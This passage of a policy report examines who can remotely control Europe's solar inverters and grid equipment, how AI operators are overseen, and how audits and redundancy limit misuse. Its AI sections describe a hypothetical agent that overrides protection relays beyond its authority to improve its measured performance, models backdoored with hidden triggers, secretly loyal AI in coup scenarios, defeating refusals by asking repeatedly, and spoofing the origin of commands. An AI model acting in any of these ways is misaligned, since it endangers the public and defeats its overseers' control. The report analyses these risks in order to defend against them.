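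Excluding companies one at a time is fairer to manufacturers that pose little risk, but it could make control more concentrated. Suppose the EU excluded only Huawei, and all of Huawei's customers moved to Sungrow. Going by past shipments, Sungrow alone would then have 168 GW, and ESMC's claim about two companies would apply to one. Excluding all of a country's manufacturers avoids this problem but punishes companies for where they are based.

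An expert group advising the European Commission wants to restrict high-risk suppliers for systems of every size, from plug-in panels to the largest solar farms, according to pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026). The restrictions would cover the small systems, where manufacturers have the most direct access.

### Kilowatts per site and gigawatts per company

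Lithuania's 100-kilowatt threshold applies to each installation, so a company could control 3 GW through 300,000 home systems of 10 kilowatts each without reaching it. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a similar gap, because it places most duties on operators of critical infrastructure and most rooftop systems are too small to qualify.

A better rule would limit the total capacity that each controlling party can reach. DNV recommends that the EU prevent companies outside trusted jurisdictions from remotely controlling combined capacity above a critical threshold, and that the limit cover updates as well as direct commands. ESMC's *Proposed amendments to the CSA2* also attributes the risk to the total capacity that a few suppliers can reach, rather than to individual installations.

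Such a rule would need an official count of the capacity each company can reach remotely, because shipment figures are a poor substitute. It would also have to count subsidiaries together, or a company with 12 GW could split into five units of 2.4 GW each and stay below a 3 GW limit.

### If Europe changes its supplier

Replacing Chinese inverters would not by itself make control less concentrated. If SMA and Fronius equally split the 168 GW that Huawei and Sungrow shipped, SMA would have 114 GW, the same as Huawei has now. An intruder in SMA's cloud service could then do as much damage as one in Huawei's could today.

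The replacement would change who can lawfully give the manufacturer orders. A German court or regulator can question and punish SMA's managers, which it could not easily do to a company acting for the Chinese government. This would mainly reduce the risk of an attack made with the manufacturer's cooperation. DNV scores risks by multiplying impact, ease and likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5. It gives such an attack 25, because it would be easy and devastating but very unlikely. It gives 36 to a compromise of the manufacturer's access without its cooperation, a risk that changing the supplier would reduce only if the new one had better security.

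DNV rates the risk from a compromised manufacturer and the risk from one that cooperates in an attack as "high", though its scores are rough judgements. It expects existing EU rules to reduce the first risk to "medium" but leave the second "high". This is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, because ordinary security rules do little to stop a company that is part of the attack.

Spreading inverters among more companies would reduce concentration, but keeping each company's remotely accessible inverters below 3 GW at full output would take an implausible number of companies. With 350 GW of inverters, 70% of that capacity remotely accessible, Europe would need at least 82 companies of equal size. SolarPower Europe expects the EU alone to have 816 GW of solar by 2030, which would require 191 companies if the 70% share stayed the same. In 2023, 12 companies made 85% of the inverters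 shipped worldwide.

Regulators could instead limit how quickly any company can switch inverters off. If a manufacturer with 12 GW could stop no more than 1 GW every 10 minutes, grid operators would have nearly two hours to notice and bring in other power. Grid companies would need an exception, because they sometimes have to reduce solar output quickly. The manufacturer must also be unable to remove the limit with an update. DNV recommends protecting an inverter's most important functions in a secure part of its hardware that even a malicious update can't change. This would probably require new hardware, so it would not help with the inverters already on Europe's roofs.

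## AI systems as remote operators

People at the manufacturer still decide how software controls solar inverters, but an AI system can take over some of those decisions. Older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote, whereas most AI now entering control rooms learns from data how to predict, recommend or act. AI's effect on human oversight depends on whether it advises an operator, controls equipment within fixed limits, or runs a site by itself.

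### What operators have installed

In most of the named uses on electricity grids, the AI suggests an action and a person sends the command. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that can give operators recommendations in real time.

California's grid operator, CAISO, has been testing an AI assistant that reads outage reports and summarises how the outages affect the grid. Staff used to sift through the reports by hand, often under time pressure. At the utility Southern California Edison, a chatbot answers engineers' questions about the company's communications network. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a review for Idaho National Laboratory, describes both cases. The research institute EPRI (2026) offers a similar tool that ranks control-room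 alarms and answers questions about them in plain English.

Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses AI agents to prepare studies of new grid connections. Amazon Web Services, which sells the agents, says they cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, Duke's engineers make all the final decisions. The agents work on plans, so engineers have time to find a mistake before it affects a breaker.

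At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco lets AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. The supplier, Yokogawa, trained the agents in a simulator, where they learned by trial and error, and then introduced them one part of the unit at a time. It left in place the plant's existing interlocks, which block or stop unsafe actions regardless of the controller's commands. The agents therefore control the unit within limits that the interlocks enforce.

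According to preliminary company figures, Fadhili uses 10–15% less steam and about 5% less electricity. Operators also intervene much less often, which saves work but gives them less practice for when they have to take over.

The closest example on the power grid is an AI system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. That number is necessarily an estimate, and ordinary automatic switches can also reroute power, so this is weak evidence of how much the AI controls.

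None of these systems runs a whole site without people. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the industry was still cautious about letting AI optimise a grid on its own. Even Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 km off Norway, will have people in charge. The oil company Aker BP plans to run it from a control room in Stavanger. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* argues that human operators in such projects should keep final authority.

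### Plans, products and access rights

Vendors describe more automated systems than their customers have bought. In May 2026, Siemens said its grid software was "laying the foundation for autonomous, resilient grids" (BDC Magazine, *Siemens' Gridscale X redefines system operations and agentic transmission planning*, 2026). Its showcase customer, the Dutch network operator Alliander, had moved 85 applications onto the platform and extended the platform's coverage to the whole medium-voltage network, but this work doesn't give an AI system control of Alliander's breakers.

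POWER Magazine's *AI-Powered Grid Management*, which promotes a trade fair, predicts that AI is likely to manage the EU's grid from 2030, but also says that AI is not replacing humans. The US Energy Department's plans are more modest. Its Genesis Mission is funding tools that support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

The word "agent" is a poor guide to what a system can do. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* compares two German examples. The Fraunhofer research institute's control-room agent can only read data in its pilots, so it works as an assistant. A pilot in a network company's planning department writes to the planning records. The article's test is whether a system has the right to change anything. This is also an owner's best test of whether an AI system has become a controlling party.

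Even a read-only AI system can influence what happens. Suppose a storm sets off 500 alarms and the operator has time to read only the 10 that the AI ranks highest. The operator still sends every command, but the AI's ranking determines which alarms the operator knows about. If the AI ranks a failing transformer's alarm eleventh, the transformer may go unchecked until it fails. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

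### One model at many sites

Copies of one AI model running 40 stations are likely to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, whereas 40 human operators have different habits and make different mistakes. Suppose the model misclassifies the sensor readings from an iced-up switch as a short circuit and opens a breaker. In an ice storm, it might do this at every station and black out all 40 districts, while a person who made the same error would black out only one.

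Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that an attacker can also plant a fault in a model so that it works normally until a particular trigger appears. A utility could test such a model for months without seeing anything wrong. Cutting the manufacturer's remote access, as Lithuania does with inverters, would not remove the danger, because the harmful instruction is already inside the model and the trigger could be a date or an unusual voltage.

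A single AI model could be copied onto a very large number of devices. The meter manufacturer Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. Those devices belong to many different utilities, but a supplier that provided one model for all of them would have influence over every utility's equipment. A regulator that measures concentration of control should therefore count shared models as well as remote connections. If two rival manufacturers license the same model, their machines could fail together even though neither company can send commands to the other's machines.

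However, engineers can correct a mistake in every copy of an AI model with one update, while retraining 40 human operators takes weeks and some of them will forget what they were taught.

### Who decides what it refuses

A human operator's willingness to refuse an order comes partly from their conscience and their life outside the company. Whether an AI system refuses depends on how its developer trained it and what its owner instructs it to do. An owner who wants obedient human operators has to find and keep them, but may only have to change a page of instructions to make an AI system obey.

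The owner can also ask again. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same request can produce different answers. Suppose a model refuses an improper order 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that it obeys at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once is about 51% after 14 attempts and about 90% after 45. A person who has refused 13 times remembers the earlier requests and may have told a colleague or a reporter, but a fresh copy of the model has no memory of them unless somebody built the system to keep one. A high refusal rate in a single test therefore protects much less than it seems to, unless the system blocks repeated requests or reports them to someone outside the owner's control.

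### Acting beyond its authority

An AI system may also exceed its authority when nobody has asked it to do anything improper. Suppose a utility tells an agent to keep the voltage at a substation within limits and to avoid interruptions. The agent has a password for the voltage regulator, and the same password also works on the protection relays. A relay keeps disconnecting a damaged line. If the agent relaxes the relay's settings, the interruptions stop and its measured performance improves, but the damaged line is left live and unprotected.

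The agent used a valid password, and no intruder was involved. It went beyond its authority because the utility had described a goal without stating the limits. Simpler learning systems have a similar problem. Stewart and colleagues warn that a badly trained controller could push the grid outside its safe limits, and that mistakes matter more when the system acts in real time.

Better instructions would help, but the model still has to interpret them. A separate password for the relays or a physical switch set to block remote changes would stop the agent even if it completely misunderstood its instructions.

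### Could AI replace everyone whose help a captor needs?

Gene Sharp argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. Their report is about seizing whole countries, but much of its reasoning applies to a control centre.

The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and other workers while staying loyal to one person. A leader with such a workforce would not have to persuade anyone to join a coup. If people went on strike afterwards, the leader could replace them, and eventually the coup's supporters as well.

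Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure for AI systems in government and the military to follow the law, and they do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default. But they worry that leaders have both the motive and the authority to weaken the requirement to follow the law. In one of their scenarios, a government hurries to deploy military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

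The loyalty could also be hidden. In another scenario, the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems, then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal too. That generation designs later ones, some of which reach the army after passing its tests. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. This shows that hidden behaviour is possible, but not that anyone could pass a loyalty through several generations of AI without being caught.

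A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military systems. An intruder using that AI would be more capable of attacking infrastructure, but would still need equipment that accepts remote commands.

The argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The systems would have to outperform top human experts at strategy, cyber offence and other skills useful for seizing power, and control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. Institutions would also have to put them in important jobs. The authors acknowledge wide disagreement about when this might happen, but say that many researchers and industry leaders find five or ten years plausible. Their estimate that a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 assumes that each copy uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

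Remote operation reduces the work that AI would have to do for someone to capture a grid. If a utility has already gone from 40 station operators to three remote ones in one room, the captor needs AI that can do the work of those three. Repairs are harder to automate, because someone still has to climb a pole when a line comes down. A captor might therefore be able to replace control-room staff years before repair crews. Even if the grid could run for only a few months with little maintenance, that may be long enough for the captor to punish a city by cutting off its power.

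### An AI that refuses better than people

The strikers who opposed Kapp's coup in 1920 cut off Berlin's electricity, gas and water. AI operators that obeyed him would have kept these running and removed one of the main pressures on his government. But AI operators built to accept orders only from the lawful government could have kept the city supplied while refusing to work for Kapp, which the strikers could not do.

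AI operators could make capture harder, because they have no jobs or families to threaten and every copy could apply the same rule. Forethought itself recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. A model that refused 99% of unlawful orders, even when someone repeated or reworded them, would be a much stronger check than staff who each had a 5% chance of refusing.

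An AI system can refuse an unlawful order only if it recognises the order as unlawful. The command to disconnect a district is the same whether the reason is a power shortage or punishment for its mayor's opinions. Local staff may know about the mayor, but an AI system may have only the information in the owner's databases, and an owner who wants to cut off the district can enter a false shortage. Giving the system independent measurements of supply and demand would make this deception harder.

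Someone would also have to verify that the AI refuses. The owner's word is worth little if the owner is the one who might seize control, and the developer may have loyalties of its own. An opinion post on Energy Central argues that nobody can ever definitively audit a large language model, or be sure that a corrected problem won't return in a slightly different form. It concludes that AI agents should never control the systems that operate the main North American grid. The post was a response to people who wanted the security rules to treat an AI agent like an employee who has passed a background check and completed the training.

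"Definitively" is a very high standard, since even a background check cannot prove that an employee is honest. A fairer comparison would measure how often people and models obey improper orders. The model should still have to meet a stricter standard than any one employee, because a wrong test result exposes every site that runs the model, rather than just the equipment that one operator controls.

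Forethought recommends that several independent groups test the models, that auditors examine the training data and code for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. The order of events therefore matters, because an owner who replaces the staff with AI before arranging independent testing has a period with neither human staff nor outside testers as a check, and little reason to end it.

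Even a fully automated captor might depend on other people, because AI systems need data centres, electricity, replacement chips and usually a company that maintains the model. If that company is independent, it could refuse to continue, much as SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal. Davidson and his co-authors could reply that AI and robots would eventually do this work too, but that would require all their strongest assumptions to hold at once. For some time, a captor would more likely depend on a few suppliers instead of many workers. This might not help the public, since those suppliers could be on the captor's side.

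### Four kinds of oversight at one substation

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four ways for people to oversee AI in critical infrastructure. Their paper is mainly about embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines), but the distinctions also work for an AI system that runs a substation. The table applies each one to a substation that supplies a small town.

| Oversight mode | Task at the substation | What happens if the operator does nothing |
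|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Disconnect a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second | The line is off before anyone can react |
| Human on the loop | Adjust the voltage as demand changes during the day | The adjustments continue |
| Human in the loop | Reconnect customers after a fault | The customers stay disconnected |
| Human in command | Share out scarce power after a storm has damaged the region's grid | The AI keeps to the limits and priorities people have already set |

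The AI can act alone when a person would be too slow, but only within fixed safety limits and with a fallback. Ordinary protective relays already handle short circuits. An owner who wants AI to improve on them can keep the relays as a separate safeguard, in line with the international technical guidance that Sharma and Pursiainen cite on using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

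When the AI adjusts voltage, the operator watches and can take over. This suits a steady task where an error develops slowly enough for someone to notice. Reconnecting customers requires a different arrangement because a repair crew may be holding the wire. The AI can propose a sequence of switching steps, but it has to wait while the operator telephones the crew.

After a severe storm, someone has to decide whether the hospital or the water pumps get power first. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave such choices to people who can be held politically and legally accountable for them, and the AI would then work within their decision.

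The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test whether these modes prevent accidents. Approval can easily become a formality, even if the company could truthfully say that a human approved every step. If 40 substations each need approval for 12 switching steps in the hour after a storm, three operators sharing the work each have about 22 seconds per request, which is too short to phone anyone.

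Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of problem an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They say overseers need to know when to act and be able to do so. They also argue that watching individual decisions is often not enough, and that someone should look for patterns over days or weeks. A strange disconnection at one substation looks like bad luck, but an engineer who compares all 40 substations may find that the same model caused every disconnection. Similarly, CERT Polska recognised an attack that staff at a single plant had taken for a contractor's mistake.

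The boundary between the modes also needs protection, because an AI that decides for itself which faults are routine can avoid asking for approval. A utility could keep a fixed list of commands that always need a person's approval and have the substation device enforce it. Under IEC 61850, commands carry a number that indicates where they came from, so the device could refuse to close a breaker on an automatic command alone. But the number is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it, and an AI with an operator's password might send commands that appear to come from a person.

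All four modes protect mainly against the AI's mistakes. Requiring a person's approval also lets that person refuse an improper order from the owner, provided the owner can't send it another way. Human command protects less against misuse by an owner, because the person who sets the limits may be the one misusing the system.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists certain uses of AI as high-risk and places extra duties on them. The entry for critical infrastructure covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger health, safety or property. This probably includes an AI system that controls a substation's protection, but not one that only forecasts next week's demand.

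Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Sharma and Pursiainen write that suitable measures can include built-in limits that the AI cannot override and a system that responds to its human operator. The overseers need enough competence, training and authority for the job. The Act does not ban fully automatic operation, so a utility could still let AI disconnect a faulty line without human approval.

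The EU has delayed these duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. Utilities that install AI before then will have to make many of the important choices about access and staffing without them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects better against a faulty system than against a dishonest owner. It requires that somebody be able to stop the AI, but that person will often work for the company that owns it. An operator who may lose their job for stopping the system has a good reason not to, despite having the formal authority. The Act would still make some forms of capture harder, because it also requires documentation and incident reports, which leave evidence for people outside the company.

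### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It is voluntary guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies are more comfortable with narrower models that predict when a machine needs maintenance or spot unusual readings.

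If the AI fails, the process should return to ordinary automation or manual control. CISA and its partners want owners to set the conditions for this switch in advance, such as a minimum level of accuracy. Staff also need to keep the skills to run equipment by hand and should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

Several of the recommendations would limit what a supplier or a misbehaving agent could do. Owners should prefer to send data out to the AI rather than give it a permanent connection into the control network. They should record the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. They should ask suppliers whether the system can run without a constant link to the supplier's cloud, and insist on being able to turn AI features off themselves.

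The security rules of NERC, which sets reliability standards for the main North American grid, currently allow no cloud services, according to slides in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR. A utility bound by those rules would have to run a control-room language model on its own computers. This would make it harder for a supplier to change the model without the utility's knowledge, but it would not make the model trustworthy.

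Many smaller utilities are less closely regulated, and Stewart and colleagues report that they have adopted cloud services quickly. They usually buy finished products because they can't afford to build or test their own. They also often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change a product, so if a small electricity cooperative follows the agencies' advice and asks for an off switch, the supplier may not provide one.

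## Audit

An audit is an examination of a controlling party's access, actions and records by someone that party does not control. A small electricity cooperative may be unable to make a supplier change its product, but it can still try to audit how the supplier has used its access. A regulator could also audit the cooperative.

### Four questions

An audit of remote control has to establish who can send commands, who has sent them, whether the equipment did what the records show, and whether anyone has undeclared access. Each question needs different evidence.

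| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send commands? | Access lists, device settings, and attempts to log in with cancelled accounts | A list can omit a forgotten account |
| Who did send them? | Command logs from both ends of the link | Several people may share an account, or an intruder may use a real operator's |
| Did the equipment do what the records show? | Measurements at the site that bypass the control system | The meter and the log may share a faulty source |
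| Is there undeclared access? | Inspection of hardware, network traffic and software | An inspector may miss something well hidden |

An audit can establish who is allowed to operate a system without establishing who is actually operating it. At Maroochy, a perfect list of the people allowed to run the council's sewage pumps would not have included Vitek Boden, who was releasing the sewage.

Undeclared access is the hardest to rule out, because no list mentions it. Suppose a utility has 200 substations, and five of them contain a mobile modem that nobody documented. An inspector visits 20 substations chosen at random. The chance of visiting at least one of the five is:

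1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196) ≈ 41%

The inspector would need to make 90 visits to raise that chance to 95%, and would still have to recognise the modem. The calculation doesn't apply if the utility chooses which substations the inspector sees.

### Records, measurements and surprise tests

A control centre usually keeps the log of its own commands, which is a poor arrangement if its owner is the one under suspicion. One remedy uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if anyone alters the data. Logging software can calculate each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

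hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 10,000, every hash from the 500th onwards stops matching. An owner with the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider needs to receive the latest hash regularly. If the outsider receives it every hour, the owner can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent. The owner can still write a false entry in the first place, or leave one out.

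Keeping copies of logs elsewhere also protects against accidents. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant erased the controllers' logs when they reset the controllers, and an off-site copy would have survived.

Measurements from another organisation's or a customer's instruments can expose false entries in a control centre's log. A neighbouring grid company's recorder or customers' electricity meters can show when the power went off, even if the control centre logged a different time. Comparing a device's program with a trusted copy finds unauthorised changes, but not a harmful function that the manufacturer included in the original.

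Surprise tests check whether safeguards work on an ordinary day. An auditor might try a former contractor's password without warning, or ask a crew to show that the key at a breaker blocks remote commands. The test must not cut anyone's power, so somebody at the utility usually needs to know about it, and that person could warn the others.

Staff can tell an auditor things that no log contains, such as that everyone on the night shift uses the same password, but they need some protection before they will. Laws against retaliation help, as does a way to speak to the auditor without going through a manager. But anonymity is hard to provide in a small control centre. If only three operators knew about an improper order, the owner has a one in three chance of guessing who reported it.

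### A breaker opens at night

Suppose a district loses power. The utility's command log shows that the operator on duty opened a breaker at 02:14:07. But a recorder at the substation, which belongs to a neighbouring grid company and has its own clock, shows the current through the breaker falling to zero at 02:09:31, 4 minutes and 36 seconds earlier.

One of the clocks may be wrong, so the auditor looks for other events that appear in both records. The times for a voltage adjustment at 01:30 and the reconnection of the district at 03:05 match to within a second, so the clocks probably agreed during the outage too. The current could also have stopped because a breaker further up the line had opened, but the recorder shows normal voltage on the supply side throughout. The breaker in question therefore opened at 02:09:31, and the operator's order came too late to have caused it.

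The auditor now knows that the log suggests the wrong cause, but doesn't know the right one. The substation device's own event list shows an earlier order that arrived through the manufacturer's maintenance connection. The operator explains that the breaker was already open on the screen, and that the 02:14 order was meant to stop an automatic system from closing it onto a possible fault. The log entry was accurate, but anyone who read it alone would have blamed the operator.

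The manufacturer's records may show whose account sent the earlier order. They still won't prove that the account's owner was at the keyboard.

The auditor could pursue the inquiry this far because the two records had separate sources. If the recorder had copied its times from the utility's server, the records would have matched, and the inquiry might have ended there.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

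The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the DNS's answers, and these signatures form a chain that begins with one root key. Someone who used this key secretly could make false answers pass the check. IANA, a function of the internet coordinating body ICANN, therefore uses the key only at witnessed ceremonies, usually four times a year according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

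IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current key holders from 17 countries. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two sites, and the other seven hold shares of a recovery key. Key holders cannot be directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the affiliate that operates the key) or Verisign (the company that maintains the root zone, the top level of the DNS).

Verisign starts the work a month or two before each ceremony by preparing a file of the keys that need signing for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. IANA staff confirm the file's hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) contains the rules for this and later steps.

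At the ceremony, at least three of the site's seven officers unlock the boxes that hold the cards for activating the key. ICANN staff then follow a written script to sign the file on a computer with no network connection. The officers never handle the key. One of them explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that their job is to watch every step and check seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags.

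People who aren't in the room can also check much of the ceremony. After the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, IANA published the planned script and an annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the device that holds the key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) also provides the signing computer's operating system and its hash, so anyone can examine the software and check their copy against the hash.

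Four of the logs record signatures prepared for a change of root key. One set was for going ahead, one for postponing the change and two for backing out. The new key came into use on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned, although it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

The DNSSEC root key could still be used secretly despite the officers' locks. Kolkman (2015), in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, points out that ICANN has to be able to use the key in an emergency. Staff would then drill the boxes open, tear the bags and take the cards. Kolkman, then an officer, checked the bags and boxes so that he could testify that nobody had done this. Each site hosts only about two ceremonies a year, so an officer might not see a torn bag for six months. Cameras and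 entry logs cover the rooms between ceremonies, but ICANN and PTI run them.

Ceremonies often depart from the script. Kolkman noted two such exceptions at his ceremony, and neither worried him. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer who had served for two years reports seeing a ceremony without exceptions for the first time. These admissions make the records more believable, because it would be suspicious if the records of a complicated procedure never showed a problem.

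A fault in the mechanism protecting a safe delayed the February 2020 ceremony, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The pandemic then made travel difficult, and IANA suggested using the officers' cards in their absence. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that in April, four key holders sent in their box keys and watched online while staff stood in for them. ICANN's board had also considered suspending the signing, but feared widespread outages. If a system can't run without witnesses present, its operators will eventually have to either proceed without them or let the system stop.

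### Compliance audits of electricity companies

Power grid operators send commands at all hours and often in a hurry, so they can't hold a ceremony for each one. American electricity companies must instead follow NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which cover things such as staff access, software updates and locked doors. NERC's regional bodies carry out most of the audits. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also leads some, in which its staff request documents, visit sites, interview employees at several levels and watch equipment in operation, according to the security vendor Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*.

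| | Root key | US electricity companies |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Usually four ceremonies a year, plus a yearly audit | Regulators set priorities each year according to risk |
| Examiners | Key holders, an accounting firm and anyone who downloads the records | NERC's regional bodies and FERC |
| What the public sees | Scripts, video, logs and the yearly audit report | Lessons and totals, mostly without company names |
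| After a failure | The operator's management draws up a plan to correct it | Companies may face penalties |

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) found that most of the companies' security procedures met the standards but that some risks and possible violations remained, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). FERC had said much the same about its 2024 audits, and Randolph (2019) reported a similar result in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff issue report based on Critical Infrastructure Protection*. The audits behind the 2025 report are not public. It is sensible to keep a utility's weak points secret, but outsiders can't tell whether the remaining risks were trivial.

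Violation counts are also hard to interpret. Five of the CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance in 2025, while the most-reported standard on grid operations and planning had 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. The backlog of unresolved violations fell by nearly half that year.

In the western region, companies' own reports of CIP violations have risen 50% in four years, notably for software updates and physical security. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) warns that the number depends partly on how good companies' internal controls are and on new versions of the standards. A utility that reports more violations than another may be less secure, or it may have searched more thoroughly.

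Penalties can be small. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reports that FERC approved a settlement in which Georgia Power will pay $175,000 for violating reliability standards. Suppose a utility saves $1 million by leaving out a safeguard and has a 10% chance of getting caught. A $175,000 penalty would cost it $17,500 on average, so the penalty alone would not persuade it to comply. An order to install the safeguard would matter more.

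The audits can also start from a mistaken idea of what a company controls. Under the CIP standards, companies rate each control system by the impact it could have on the grid, and the rating determines which safeguards it needs. *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance in findings from annual bulk power* (Beard, 2025) quotes FERC's report as warning that a company that gets this rating wrong may not apply the right safeguards. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC also wants companies to consider small, distributed generators and batteries when they rate their control centres. Otherwise an aggregator's rating would leave out equipment that it controls but does not own.

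More solar and wind companies are coming under NERC's rules. The first-quarter edition of WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) projected about 150 new owners of inverter-based plants. The American part of WECC's region had 365 registered generator owners in February. But NERC's registered roles cover those who own, operate and plan the grid, not equipment makers. An auditor can ask a utility how it checks its inverter supplier, but this is much less direct than examining the supplier's cloud service.

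### Late, dependent or looking at the wrong thing

An audit usually takes place after the act. If a manager cuts off power to the same district every few weeks, evidence from one outage can prevent the next, but an audit can't restore power to a hospital during an outage. The expectation of being caught may deter some people from acting at all, but it is a weak deterrent to a foreign intruder beyond the reach of the courts, or to a ruler who expects to control the courts afterwards.

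Auditors may also depend on the people they audit. The accounting firm that examines the root key's operator every year must be independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign, but the operator pays for the audit, and its managers decide how to correct any deficiency. Publishing the report and the ceremony records makes a lenient audit easier to spot. The key holders probably do not face the same financial pressure, though people who work together for years may become less critical. Four of the 21 have served since 2010, although IANA's practice statement calls for limited terms.

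Auditors who are independent of a company may still be subject to government control. The officer writing for APNIC points out that both root key sites are in the United States, whose government could keep foreign key holders from attending. The Pentagon's inspector general had a conflict of interest when senators asked him to examine the Starshield limits in Ukraine, because the orders may have come from the White House.

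Finally, a company can comply with every rule and still misuse its control. If an owner cuts power to a district to punish it for its mayor's criticism, and has the operator falsely record a shortage, all four audit questions still have satisfactory answers. An authorised person sent the command, the breaker opened as recorded, and nobody had hidden access. A checklist of security rules gives the auditor no reason to check whether the shortage was real.

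### Outside audits of AI developers

Moves in 2026 to require outside audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, extended the idea to AI developers. These audits could help answer questions that a utility cannot, such as whether a developer trained a hidden loyalty into its model.

An audit of the developer does not cover what happens after a utility installs the model. The developer may not know that the utility gave the model a password that also works on its protection relays, or told it to put uninterrupted service above everything else. An auditor at the developer's offices can't see whether a breaker moved or find an undocumented modem in a substation. An audit requirement for developers of the largest general-purpose models would also not cover smaller, specialised models, such as the agents that control part of the Fadhili gas plant.

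Utilities could connect the two kinds of audit by checking that the model they run is the version the auditor tested. A published hash would let them do this, as it does for the root key's signing software. They would need to repeat the check after every update. Even if the hash matched, the model could behave differently with different instructions and access to real equipment.

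## Redundancy and shared control

An audit usually exposes misuse only after it has done harm. Owners can also design a system in advance so that no single failure stops it and no single person can misuse it. Ordinary redundancy serves the first aim by providing spare capacity, so that a job continues when one means of doing it is lost. Shared authorisation serves the second by requiring several parties to approve an order before the equipment obeys it.

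A second control centre under the same management only provides a backup if something like a fire closes the first. A manager who wants to black out a district can give the order at either centre, and an intruder gains a second place to send commands from.

### Backup control centres

The US energy regulator, FERC, requires spare capacity of this kind for the electricity grid. Its *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2011) approved a rule requiring the organisations that run the transmission network and balance supply with demand to have a plan and facilities for working without their main control centre. The later version, NERC's *EOP-008-2*, lists what the backup needs, including data links, voice communication, a power source, physical and cyber security, and tools that show operators the state of the grid. The plan must state who decides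 when to switch to the backup and what operators do until it is fully working, which must be within two hours of losing the main control centre.

If a control centre is out of service for two hours, the electricity supply can continue because equipment at the sites keeps running on its own settings. However, operators may be slow to respond if something else goes wrong during that time.

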